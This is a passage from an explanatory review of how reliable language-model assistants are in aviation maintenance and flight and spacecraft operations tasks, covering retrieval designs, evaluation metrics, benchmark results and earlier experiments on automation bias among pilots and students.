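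Signé, Belkacem and colleagues (2025), in *SEBRAG*, tested how much an assistant's answers depend on its search, using another light aircraft's manual. They had Google's Gemini write 100 questions with answers from the manual and checked them by hand. They then ran an ordinary retrieval assistant twice, once with five passages picked by the normal search and once with the passage containing the answer guaranteed to be among the five. They compared the assistant's answers with reference answers using ROUGE-1, which scores word overlap from 0 to 1. With Meta's Llama 3.3 as the language model, guaranteeing the right passage raised the score from 0.477 to 0.694. Making the model copy its answers instead of writing them never raised the score by more than 0.07.

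ROUGE-1 counts shared words, so this is only indirect evidence of whether answers are correct. It agrees with tests in other fields that Immordino and colleagues cite, in which many incomplete or incorrect answers came from missing passages rather than faulty writing. A company that wants a more reliable assistant may therefore gain more from better splitting and searching of its documents than from a newer language model.

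### Free answers from retrieved passages

Most assistants let the model write freely once it has the passages. For the Cessna test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 400 questions from the 961-page manual. Two maintenance researchers and two certified mechanics checked them and rewrote any that seemed unrealistic. Ha and colleagues then measured what share of the relevant pages the search found:

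| Questions about | In first place | In the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 73.50% | 95.00% |
| Diagrams | 47.33% | 84.00% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 77.50% | 94.50% |
| Specifications | 77.50% | 100% |
| All | 68.95% | 93.37% |

(The study's discussion gives 92.87% for the last percentage, but the results for the four types of question average 93.37%.) Results were worst for diagrams, partly because of how the manual labels them. One question asked for the figure that shows where a heading sensor goes. Its title, "Forward Avionics Equipment Installation", doesn't name the sensor, and the procedure refers only to "Figure 201", a number that recurs in every chapter.

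GPT-4.1 answered 100 of the questions using the five pages found for each. On average, the search and answer together took about 17 seconds and cost slightly less than one US cent. The researchers scored the answers with BERTScore, which matches each word in the answer to the most similar word in the reference, and vice versa, then combines the average similarities from both directions. The mean score was 0.872, which the researchers report as 87.20% similarity.

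The study did not grade the answers as right or wrong, so this score does not mean that 87% of them were right. In one published example, the assistant was asked for the torque range for a half-inch steel tube fitting and correctly gave 450 to 500 inch-pounds. That answer scored 0.866, below the average, apparently because it was wordier than the reference. As with MAUVE, a wrong number would probably barely change the score. The study therefore supports a claim about the search but not about the error rate of the finished answers.

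An assistant for airworthiness directives comes closer to an error rate. Rasaq, Siddula and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management*, loaded 50 FAA directives onto a small computer that works without an internet connection, for use in remote hangars. Three of the researchers work at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer. Their measure is

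fidelity = (statements that the retrieved text supports) / (all statements in the answer)

The average was 0.83, so roughly one statement in six had no support in the text the model was given. The study doesn't report how many questions the average covers or who judged the statements. The language model was a three-billion-parameter version of Llama, the largest that ran reliably on the device. A bigger model might well do better.

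Rasaq and colleagues asked a model running on a small computer how to deal with the ignition of fibreglass insulation. It recommended putting protective sleeving on the wiring, rerouting the wire bundles and repairing any damage, according to a 1995 Boeing service bulletin. On a laptop, the same model instead recommended reworking or replacing certain air ducts within six years. The researchers attribute the problem to the model merging corrective actions from several related directives. A mechanic would see only one of the two answers, and either would look like a proper instruction.

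Fidelity scores also don't account for omissions. The researchers asked what to do about aircraft seats whose backs can rotate too far. The small computer's answer was to reorient a retaining pin, and it included the bulletin to follow. The laptop's answer included an inspection and the 30-day deadline but left out the bulletin. Both answers could score a perfect 1.0, although a mechanic who got only the first would not know about the deadline.

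The largest collection in these studies belongs to an assistant that covers more than 10,000 NASA technical documents and reports of lessons from past missions. In *RAG in the Aerospace Domain*, Petniunas, Iturra-Bocaz and Galuscakova (2026) compared Llama and OpenAI models in this assistant. They conclude from automatic measures and user studies that retrieval works well for both technical and non-technical users. User studies are a good way to test whether people can work with a tool, but they are less reliable for finding wrong answers, because people usually don't know the right answer to the questions they ask.

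### Answers cut word for word from the manual

One way to prevent writing errors is to have the model select text from the source instead of writing an answer. Signé and colleagues at the Airbus subsidiary Airbus Protect and the University of Toulouse designed an assistant in which software numbers every word in the retrieved passages. The language model outputs only the choice of passage and the numbers of the first and last words to quote. An ordinary program then extracts those words and shows them to the user. When asked what the aircraft is used for, the model should select words 149 to 153 of a passage, which read "sporting, recreation and tourist flying".

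When an answer is copied from the stored manual text, the technician cannot receive an altered torque value or an invented step unless that text is itself faulty. But the model may select the wrong words. Signé and colleagues tested this separately by telling two models exactly which text to extract. Llama 3.3 selected precisely the right words in 59% of cases, and a version of it trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 76%. When the words were not numbered, the rates were 3% and 6%. A selection that misses by a word or two is still genuine manual text, but omitting "do not" would reverse the instruction.

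The researchers measured hallucination with HHEM, a model trained to estimate how consistent a text is with its source. A score of 1 is best.

| Language model | Search | Free answer | Cut text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Ordinary | 0.836 | 0.939 |
| Llama 3.3 | Right passage guaranteed | 0.920 | 0.943 |
| DeepSeek version | Ordinary | 0.794 | 0.931 |
| DeepSeek version | Right passage guaranteed | 0.876 | 0.933 |

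Cutting answers directly from the passages improved the score in every case, but for Llama the gain was 0.10 with the ordinary search and only 0.02 when the right passage was certain to be there. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from questions where the search has failed. On those questions, a model that has to cut its answer from the passages will give a genuine sentence about something else instead of inventing an answer, which Signé and colleagues warn can also mislead. They suggest letting the model report that the passages contain no answer, which models tended not to do in the engineers' test by Silva and colleagues.

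Despite the improvement, Llama's ROUGE-1 score with the ordinary search fell from 0.477 when it wrote answers freely to 0.377 when it cut them from the manual. The reference answers were extracts from the manual, which should have favoured cutting, so Llama was evidently choosing the wrong passage fairly often. The DeepSeek version's score rose from 0.313 to 0.365 but stayed below Llama's. The method also allows only one cut per answer, so it can't yet combine a torque value from one section with a warning from another.

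A second measure of hallucination, "faithfulness", gave a contradictory result. Another language model acts as judge, reading each answer and counting the statements that the passages support. When the right passage was guaranteed, freely written answers scored 0.921 with both models, while answers copied from the passage scored slightly lower, at 0.896 and 0.898. Text copied from a passage can hardly contradict it, so many of the lost points are probably the judge's mistakes. The researchers found clear examples of such mistakes. When asked how to move the aircraft on the ground, both models answered correctly in all six set-ups, but the judge marked three of the six answers as hallucinated. If an assistant's reported faithfulness is 90%, the missing 10% could therefore come from the judge's errors rather than the assistant's.

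### Links that open the certified manual

*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) describes a search system for maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO) that shows technicians no model-written instructions. The technician types a question, such as "landing gear is not retracting properly". The system compares it with the titles of the manual's tasks and of the chapters that contain them, and picks 50 candidates. A language model receives the candidates' titles and returns only a list of numbers that ranks them. If the list is malformed, the system keeps the original order. The technician chooses a task from the list and opens it in the airline's certified viewer.

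Jo argues that the rules require technicians to read the certified manual itself, even if a rewritten version means exactly the same. This reading is stricter than the EU rule on task cards, which permits an accurate transcription. Under either reading, the design has the practical advantage that an out-of-date index need not lead to an out-of-date instruction, because titles change less often than procedures and the text comes from the viewer.

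For the main test, GPT-4o wrote 49,643 queries for 8,229 tasks in the Boeing 737 maintenance and fault isolation manuals. Many of the queries contained deliberate typing errors like those people make when using a tablet with gloves on.

| Method | Right task first | Right task in the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 46.79% | 73.06% |
| Search by embeddings | 60.65% | 85.34% |
| The same, reordered by Llama 3.3 | 79.24% | 91.64% |

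The language model helps, particularly with misspelled queries. On the maintenance manual, typing errors reduced the keyword search's top-five accuracy from 87.57% to 63.38%, but the search reordered by the model lost less than three percentage points. A technician who always opened the first task on the list would still open the wrong one about one time in five. Technicians therefore need to read several titles and choose between them, which Jo says they already do.

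Ten licensed technicians from a Korean airline then tried the system. Each looked for ten tasks, once in English and once in Korean, for 197 searches in all. The right task was among the first ten results in 90.9% of searches and among the first five in 86.3%. Jo takes the 90.9% as confirmation of the 91.64% from the large test, but the 90.9% is for ten results and the 91.64% is for five. For five results, the technicians' figures were 88.7% in English and 84.0% in Korean. The English figure is encouragingly close to the 90.81% that the same language model achieved in the large test.

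Some failures came from hangar shorthand. One technician typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove", where L2 means the second door on the left, and the search did not find "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal". In Korean, a part may have both a translated name and a phonetic spelling of its English name, and the search sometimes recognised only one.

Both tests probably overstate how well the system performs. GPT-4o wrote its queries from the same titles that the search uses. The technicians also started from the official title and reworded it, so they knew exactly what to look for in the list. A technician who finds a leaking coupling has no title to start from and may not recognise the right one in the list.

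The time saving is the study's most striking claim, but it has the weakest evidence. Searches took 18 seconds on average, measured until the technician had confirmed the task in the manual. The technicians estimated that their usual method takes 6.35 minutes and that it took them 15.41 minutes when they were juniors, which gives reductions of 95.3% and 98.1%. The system timed the 18-second searches, but the technicians estimated the other times from memory because Jo could not install a timer in the airline's viewer. The trial also took place in a laboratory with a mock viewer. A large saving is still likely, since the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 20 to erase it.

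Faulty text can still reach the technician through a preview of the task, which they can read before opening the viewer. Another model extracts this preview from the manual's pages. In a check on 40 Airbus and Boeing manuals, 1.85% of the characters were wrong, equivalent to 37 on a page of 2,000. The preview is good enough for recognising a task, but a technician who also took the torque value from it would lose the design's protection against faulty text.

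### A correct quotation of the wrong task

All three designs can lead a mechanic to the wrong procedure. Suppose the mechanic asks how to replace the new hydraulic pump on aircraft 133, and the search finds the page for the old pump. An assistant that writes its own answer will paraphrase that page, one that extracts text will quote it, and one that provides links will point to it. Fidelity, faithfulness and HHEM scores could all be perfect, because these metrics compare the answer with the retrieved passage without checking whether the passage applies to the new pump.

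| Error | Free answer | Text cut from the manual | Link to the certified manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number or invented step | Possible | Only if the stored text is faulty | No |
| Missing warning | Possible | Possible if the cut is too short | No, if the technician reads the whole task |
| Superseded revision | Possible if the stored copy is old | Possible if the stored copy is old | No, if the viewer is current |
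| Wrong task or wrong aircraft | Possible | Possible | Possible |

In Jo's tests, the recurring failure was confusion between tasks with nearly identical titles but different contents, such as cleaning jobs that differ in the tools or the stage of maintenance. "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal" are also separate tasks, in different parts of the manual. Searching the full text of the procedures as well as the titles might distinguish some of these pairs, but the index would then need rebuilding at every revision.

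The studies did not measure how often assistants answered from the wrong revision of a manual or for the wrong aircraft configuration. Signé and colleagues and Ha and colleagues each used one edition of one manual, so their assistants could not retrieve a superseded page. Jo lists as a limitation that the system has no information about which aircraft the technician is working on. The figures of over 90% therefore come from an easier task than answering questions in an airline's hangar, where one library covers several aircraft variants and years of modifications.

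Ordinary software could remove much of this risk. The work order already identifies the aircraft, so the software could hide every task that does not apply to that serial number before the search begins. This filter would be only as accurate as the airline's records of its modifications, but it would work the same way every time. To test it, an airline could take pairs of tasks that differ only in which aircraft they apply to, ask the same question for a serial number from each group, and count how often the wrong task appears.

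Results from an airline's maintenance operation would be more informative than any of these laboratory tests. In August 2025, Lufthansa Group and EASA presented a study of a language model assistant for troubleshooting, but as of early October 2026 no results appear to be public.

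## Error rates on flight and spacecraft operations tasks

A pilot who gets a briefing shortly before departure can't check every line against its source, so a model's errors are probably more likely to go unnoticed in operations than in a design office. Some tests of operations tasks closely resemble the work of dispatchers and crews, while others are laboratory proxies that measure an ability such work might require.

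### Reading notices to pilots

NOTAMs are short notices full of abbreviations, such as "RWY 17L/35R CLSD" for a closed runway. For *NOTAM-Evolve*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 of them from worldwide traffic in 2024. Two dispatchers independently filled in a form for each notice, and a third settled their disagreements. The form for a runway notice has fields for the airport, the runway, the aircraft and flights affected, and whether the restriction applies to take-offs, landings or both. Models were given the notice, instructions and data about the airport, and filled in the same form. An answer counted as correct only if every field matched the dispatchers' answers.

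| Method | Lights | Areas | Runways | Taxiways | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns, no language model | 37.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% | 39.6% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 85.1% | 77.0% | 91.4% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | 87.1% | 79.2% | 92.4% | 82.8% |
| The researchers' own model | 62.0% | 72.5% | 83.6% | 86.8% | 76.2% |

Even the best result on runways, from a small model trained on its own right and wrong answers, was wrong about one time in six. The system also rewords each notice in five ways, produces an answer from each version, and keeps the most common one. Without that step, its average score fell to 72.1%.

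These error rates don't directly measure danger. A wrong entry for the type of flight lowers the score as much as a missed runway, and some answers that earn full marks would not help a crew much. The published instructions require the model to treat a partial closure as a full one, and the form has no field for the remaining length. In the earlier example, in which the last 600 metres of a runway are closed, "closed" would be marked correct, but the crew would still not know how much runway they had.

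Liu and colleagues also describe a notice that closes all of Choiseul Bay airport. A system that doesn't connect the airport with its runway may record only the airport as closed. Flight-planning software that looks only for closed runways could then treat the runway as usable. The researchers present this as a failure of reasoning, but they instruct models to extract only what the notice explicitly states, so a model that left out the runway would be following instructions. An airline could cause the same omission with a similarly cautious instruction.

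Much the same team tested five models on a second collection of 12,347 notices. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Knots*, scored them by F1, the balance of precision and recall, and again required exact matches. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best overall:

| Notices about | F1 without examples | F1 with five worked examples | Average number of rules to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aids | 95.8% | 96.3% | 4.7 |
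| Ground facilities | 90.9% | 91.7% | 4.3 |
| Runways and taxiways | 80.5% | 84.2% | 6.4 |
| Airspace | 68.5% | 77.4% | 7.2 |
| Flight hazards | 66.2% | 84.3% | 6.6 |

Models perform worst on notices that require more rules, and worked examples help most with notices about airspace and hazards. The test set was a tenth of the collection and had only about 130 runway and taxiway notices, so differences of two or three points between models on those notices mean little.

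An expert read 500 notices and marked information that mattered for safety or efficiency but that a predefined form would not capture, such as a mention of snow. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, found 83% of these details. If a briefing contained five of them and the misses were independent, the model would find all five about 39% of the time. The 83% figure is uncertain because it relies on one expert's markings, and a larger model might do better.

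Liu and colleagues then had the same model work in several roles. In the discovery stage, it proposed, analysed and checked details, which raised the share found to 96%, but 16% of its proposals were wrong or unimportant. Adding a staged debate cut those to 8% and raised F1 from 89% to 92%, but it also raised the share of missed details from 4% to 7%. The higher-scoring system is therefore worse for pilots if they can skip an unimportant line but can't tell when one is missing. However, the researchers built the system to improve their form, not to brief crews.

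Both collections come close to real use because they consist of real notices and dispatchers chose the fields. The main difference is that a model reads one notice at a time in these tests, while a briefing contains many and someone has to decide which ones matter for the flight.

### A summary that leaves out a closed runway

Summaries are harder to mark than forms because they have no single correct wording. A common solution is to measure how closely a summary resembles one written by an expert. Hoole published a collection of 47,723 reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System for this purpose. A model summarizes the reporter's account, and software uses ROUGE to compare the result with a NASA expert's synopsis. The task mirrors real use, since people at NASA already write these synopses, but the ROUGE score is a proxy for the summary's quality.

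An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a dispatcher has summarised the long briefing for a flight that will arrive at 23:00, using 20 statements totalling 300 words. One statement concerns the alternate, the airport where the crew will divert if they can't land at the destination: "Alternate airport: the only runway is closed from 22:00 to 05:00 tonight." A model produces the same summary word for word, except that it omits this 12-word sentence.

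In ROUGE-1, precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's text. All 288 of the model's words are in the reference, so

precision = 288/288 = 1

recall = 288/300 = 0.96

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.96 / (1 + 0.96) = 0.98

A second model includes the closure and every other fact but uses its own words. Its summary also has 300 words, of which 210 match the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.70. The first summary scores far higher, but a crew who receive it will take off with fuel to divert to an alternate airport where they can't land. They may not learn of the closure until they have to divert there, because they have no particular reason to listen to the airport's recorded broadcast before then.

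MITRE's *ALUE*, an open-source test framework, scores summaries by their claims instead of their words. According to MITRE's *Summarization*, another language model breaks the texts into separate claims and compares them. In the invented example, the second summary would now score 1. The first would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 19/20, or 0.95, so its F1 would be 0.97. This method improves on ROUGE because it ranks the summaries correctly and can list the missing claim. But 0.97 still looks excellent, because the closed runway counts no more than a faulty taxiway light.

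A suitable test would have dispatchers mark the critical items in advance, fail any summary that omits one regardless of its overall score, and report the failure rate. If 3 of 200 summaries left out a critical closure, the failure rate would be 1.5%, which would be more useful to an airline than a mean F1 of 0.97.

In ALUE, models summarise text, take multiple-choice aviation exams, answer questions from retrieved documents and extract facts such as an aircraft's tail number. The sample text for summarising is about a passenger flight that left Denver half an hour late, and it is much plainer than a NOTAM. MITRE plans harder tasks that would be closer to the decisions crews make, including reading airspace boundaries from charts and consulting an aircraft's manual for the right flap and thrust settings.

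MITRE's announcement of ALUE and the online documentation give no model scores, so they provide no error rate to compare with the NOTAM results. An airline can use ALUE to measure one itself, because it accepts a company's own documents and runs on the company's own machines. However, ALUE's claim-based scores depend on the judging model. If that model misses the runway claim in the source, it will not detect that the summary omits it.

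### Weather reports and dispatch

Airports issue weather observations in a code called METAR, in which "24015G28KT" means a wind from 240 degrees at 15 knots, gusting to 28. No public study seems to report how often language models misread METARs.

An airline can largely avoid the problem if its briefing tool decodes METARs with ordinary software before giving them to the language model. METARs follow a fixed format, so the software decodes them the same way every time. The model might still leave the gusts out of its summary.

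There also seem to be no tests of language models on dispatch decisions, such as choosing a route or an alternate. The experiments on how dispatchers rely on planning software used older automation. The NOTAM results cover only part of what a dispatcher reads and none of the decisions based on it.

### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* tests a model's actions in simulated emergencies rather than its text. The model acts as the pilot who monitors the instruments and operates the systems while another pilot flies. It can read gauges and set controls, and the simulator responds according to the handbook for a Cessna 172S or a Piper PA-44-180. A run succeeds only if every required goal is met at the end and the model never breaks a safety rule, even briefly.

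*AeroCopilotBench* tested twelve models on 73 emergencies, three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 72.6%. Most failures were omissions. In 1,068 of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved all the critical goals but left some other required item undone. In another 516, it missed a critical goal. In only 20 did it complete the whole task but break a safety rule.

Models also left out steps that they had carried out in other runs of the same emergency. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on 53.4% of the emergencies. If its chance of success were 72.6% on every emergency, that figure would be about 38% (0.726³). Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular emergencies, which repeated testing can identify. A single success is weak evidence that a model handles an emergency reliably, especially if the model is less consistent. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 45.7%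 of its runs, but in all three runs on only 20.5% of the emergencies.

The models could not consult the handbook's emergency procedures or a checklist. A real crew has both, so the test measures what models can do from memory and probably overstates the errors of an assistant that can open the checklist. The scoring is more realistic than the set-up, because a run fails if the model omits even one item.

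### The right format with impossible values

*PilotBench* tests whether a model's numerical predictions make physical sense. Researchers recorded more than 38 hours of training flights in two types of light aircraft and cut them into 708 segments. Each of 41 language models received a series of past positions and had to predict the aircraft's next position and attitude (its pitch and bank angles) in a fixed format. Software then checked whether each answer followed the format, filled in every field and gave valid values, and measured how far those values were from the recording.

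| Model | Answers in the right format | Valid values | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 91.5% | 9.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 46.5% | 9.7 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 100% | 0.7% | 483.8 |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 2.7% | 97.7% | 9.7 |

GLM-4-9B-Chat filled in every field in the right format, but almost none of the values were valid. A program that checked only the format would accept all its answers. QVQ-72B-Preview gave good numbers but often failed to follow the instructions. Checking values against physical limits is easy and would catch most of GLM-4-9B-Chat's errors, but it would miss a plausible wrong value, such as an altitude 200 feet too low.

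The combined scores partly hide this gap. PilotBench calculates how well a model follows instructions as

instruction score = 0.5 × fields filled in + 0.3 × valid values + 0.2 × right format

This gives GLM-4-9B-Chat an instruction score of 50 + 0.2 + 20, or about 70 out of 100, although nearly all its answers are useless. The instruction score makes up 40% of the overall score, and accuracy the rest. The researchers match overall scores of 90 or more with RNP 0.1, a navigation standard under which an aircraft must stay within 0.1 nautical miles of its intended path for 95% of the flight. Qwen3-32B scored 90.2, but handling of the form counts for 40% of that score, so it can't establish how closely an aircraft would keep to its path.

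Ordinary forecasting software was more accurate than the language models, with an average error of 7.0 for the best program and 9.5 for the best language model. The published averages have no unit and appear to combine quantities as different as altitude and bank angle, so they are useful only for ranking. In a smaller comparison by phase of flight, the language models' errors rose above 13 in the climb and on the approach, while the specialised program's stayed below 8. Height, speed and configuration change together in these phases, and the crew are busiest.

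The flights are real, but the task is a proxy, since extrapolating a flight path doesn't require a language model. Most of the models were from 2024 and early 2025, but the finding that correct formatting is no evidence of correct content is likely to hold for newer ones. The researchers reasonably suggest leaving the numbers to specialised software.

### Interpreting a spacecraft's manoeuvres

*AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out why a satellite moved. Analysts face this question when another satellite approaches and an operator needs to know whether it is correcting its orbit or coming to inspect. The test is a proxy for that work because its 133 scenarios are simulations with added sensor noise and made-up reports, some of them contradictory. It does not cover the procedures flight controllers use to operate their own spacecraft.

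In the 399 questions, models name the purpose of a manoeuvre (66 questions), estimate physical values such as the change in speed (241) or rate the threat to another satellite (92). The researchers chose models small enough that a satellite might one day carry them, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models. The best scores were 67.7% on purpose, by Qwen3-32B, and 66.7% on threat, by QwQ-32B, so even the leading model on each of these two tasks got about a third of the scored answers wrong.

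The study excludes missing answers from its scores, which partly determines the ranking. GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, scored 64.6% on questions about purpose, or 42 right answers out of 65. Qwen3-32B scored 67.7%, or at most 42 out of 62, so it leads without having answered more questions correctly. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion parameters answered only 99 of the 399 questions, and its 50% score on purpose questions covers only the ones it answered. An operator who needs an answer before the next manoeuvre would count a missing one as a failure.

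The numerical estimates need similar care. The study measures the relative error,

relative error = |estimate − true value| / |true value|

and reports a median of 0.0046 for Qwen3-32B, or less than half a percent. But the software could extract comparable numbers for only 111 of the 241 questions. QwQ-32B has a median error of zero, based on 60 questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that it often repeated values already given in the scenario, which would make this a test of reading more than of orbital mechanics. Gemma-3-27B had a median error of 85%, although it named the purpose of a manoeuvre correctly more than half the time.

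A language model also graded the models' written reasoning from 1 to 5. GPT-OSS received the best marks, including 4.40 for logic. QwQ-32B received 3.73 for logic but rated threats more accurately (66.7% against 59.1% for GPT-OSS). An analyst who chose between these two models by the quality of their explanations would have picked the one that rated threats less accurately. However, the differences in accuracy are small for so few questions, and the study has no human experts for comparison.

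## Over-reliance in experiments with cockpit and dispatch automation

A wrong briefing does more harm when the people who receive it don't notice the error. By the 1990s, psychologists were measuring whether people in aviation noticed such errors, using warning systems and planning software that were usually right. Much of what people now say about over-reliance on AI goes back to three of these experiments.

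### Omission errors and commission errors

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed. They looked for omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not announce it. They also looked for commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction or warning, either without checking other instruments or despite what those instruments show. Because both terms describe what the person does, a hazard missing from a language model's draft can cause an omission error but is not itself one.

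The pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation did not announce, and nearly all of them acted on a false engine-fire warning that no other instrument supported. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were later likely to remember expected signs that had not been there. A pilot's sincere statement that they checked the other instruments is therefore weak evidence that they did, and a reviewer's signature on a document may also be weak evidence that they checked it.

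People also miss things when they have no automation, so these percentages can't show that the automation caused the misses without a comparison group.

### Students with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

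Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and displayed instructions for responding. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and displayed a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
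| Missed events, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | (no aid to follow) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students who had the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for those without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

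The aid still helped the students overall. They handled about 11 more events correctly where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. At the same level of reliance, this advantage would have disappeared if the aid had failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally serious, which they are not in a real cockpit.

Later accounts tend to omit the favourable half of this result. Even the abstract by Skitka and colleagues reports that participants without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of all 100. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cited the study as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design.

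*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) also misreports the results of Skitka and colleagues, giving an omission rate of 55% and a commission rate approaching 100%. Those are the rates for the airline pilots in the 1998 experiment. The students' rates were 41% and 65%. The discussion in the NASA report misstates the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%. They missed an average of 2.44 out of six, so their accuracy was 59%. The 65% is probably the commission rate, used by mistake.

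### Why people stop checking a reliable aid

The best-known explanation for over-reliance comes from a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. According to Okumura's summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review attributes both complacency (relying on the automation and watching it less) and automation bias to how people divide their attention. People are most likely to skip an independent check when they are busy with other tasks.

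People may come to over-rely on an aid because each look at a gauge takes attention away from another task. If the aid reports nearly every event, looking almost never reveals anything new, so the person looks less often. This is usually sensible, but the person may then miss a failure of the aid that a look would have caught, and may never find out. The aid then seems as reliable as before, so the person has no reason to go back to checking.

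Skitka's results partly fit this account. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But excessive trust can't fully explain the errors, because the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. They may have expected the aid to fail sometimes but not been checking when it did.

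The students with the aid did not track the target measurably better than the others, as would be expected if their attention had moved from the gauges to the joystick. They also found the work just as difficult. The experiment does not show where their attention went.

Skitka also writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but a table in the same report suggests the opposite. Students who believed a larger share of the instructions were wrong tended to make fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Suspicion may not have protected them, since students who caught more of the failures could also report more of them. Similarly, an engineer who has never caught a language model in an error may conclude that it makes none.

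### Airline pilots and a poor route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied a task that is slower and less repetitive than watching gauges, and closer to reviewing a document. Thirty airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, rerouted four flights around storms. Each group of ten pilots used a different version of a planning program.

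In the first version, the pilot sketched a route point by point and the computer calculated fuel and time. The second version could also search for the shortest route within limits that the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The third version displayed such a route automatically as soon as the case began.

| Pilots (of ten) who chose the computer's route | Case 1, reasonable route | Case 3, poor route | Case 4, debatable route |
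|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Computer search on request | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 | 4 | 7 |

(The pilots who only sketched never saw a suggestion, so their figures count those who arrived at the same or a similar route by themselves.)

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The program treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms over Texas that could have merged. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues state that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one, in groups of ten. If the design made no difference, a gap this large would still occur about three times in ten.

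The first case gives firmer evidence that suggestions influence people's choices. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took it, while only two of the other ten chose the same route, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. The suggested route was reasonable, though. In the second case, the computer clearly helped. Four of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own routes went south of the storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three of the ten had not looked at the wind map. Of the other 20 pilots, 19 went north.

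Layton and colleagues reject "overreliance" as an explanation for the third case. Nine of the ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either other group. Several of them drew up the better western route, noticed that the forecast showed moderate turbulence on its last third, and discarded it. They took the eastern route because it was the one left, without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

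The pilots who sketched had to choose every leg of the flight themselves. In the first case, this led them to zoom in on the point where the shortest route turned close to the storm, and several asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The researchers admit that they overlooked this uncertainty when they designed the case.

Choosing the eastern route is still over-reliance in the sense of accepting a wrong output. But these pilots did check, and they held their own alternative to a standard that they never applied to the computer's route. Telling them to be more careful might therefore have changed little. Having them examine both routes for the same list of dangers would have been more useful. An engineer who compares a model's draft with his own idea can make the same mistake.

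*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers, who plan the same routes from the ground. All the figures above are for pilots.

### Accountability, a second crew member and training

Companies usually respond to such errors by making someone responsible, adding a second person or reminding people to check. The experiments tested all three, with mostly discouraging results.

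Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, by comparing pilots with one another, so conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their work. The pattern does not show that a company can make people feel accountable by requiring a signature.

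Skitka tested the other measures on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid. In each pair, both students were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. A second crew member did not significantly change either number.

With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but almost certainly not a large one. If two people each miss 31% of events (1.85 out of six) independently, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time, and a drop from 31% to 10% would almost certainly have shown up in the results. The two students evidently did not check independently. They shared a screen and an aid, as the mechanic and the inspector in the torque example share a task card. Skitka adds that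 automation bias also persisted among professional pilots who flew in pairs, although that experiment had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

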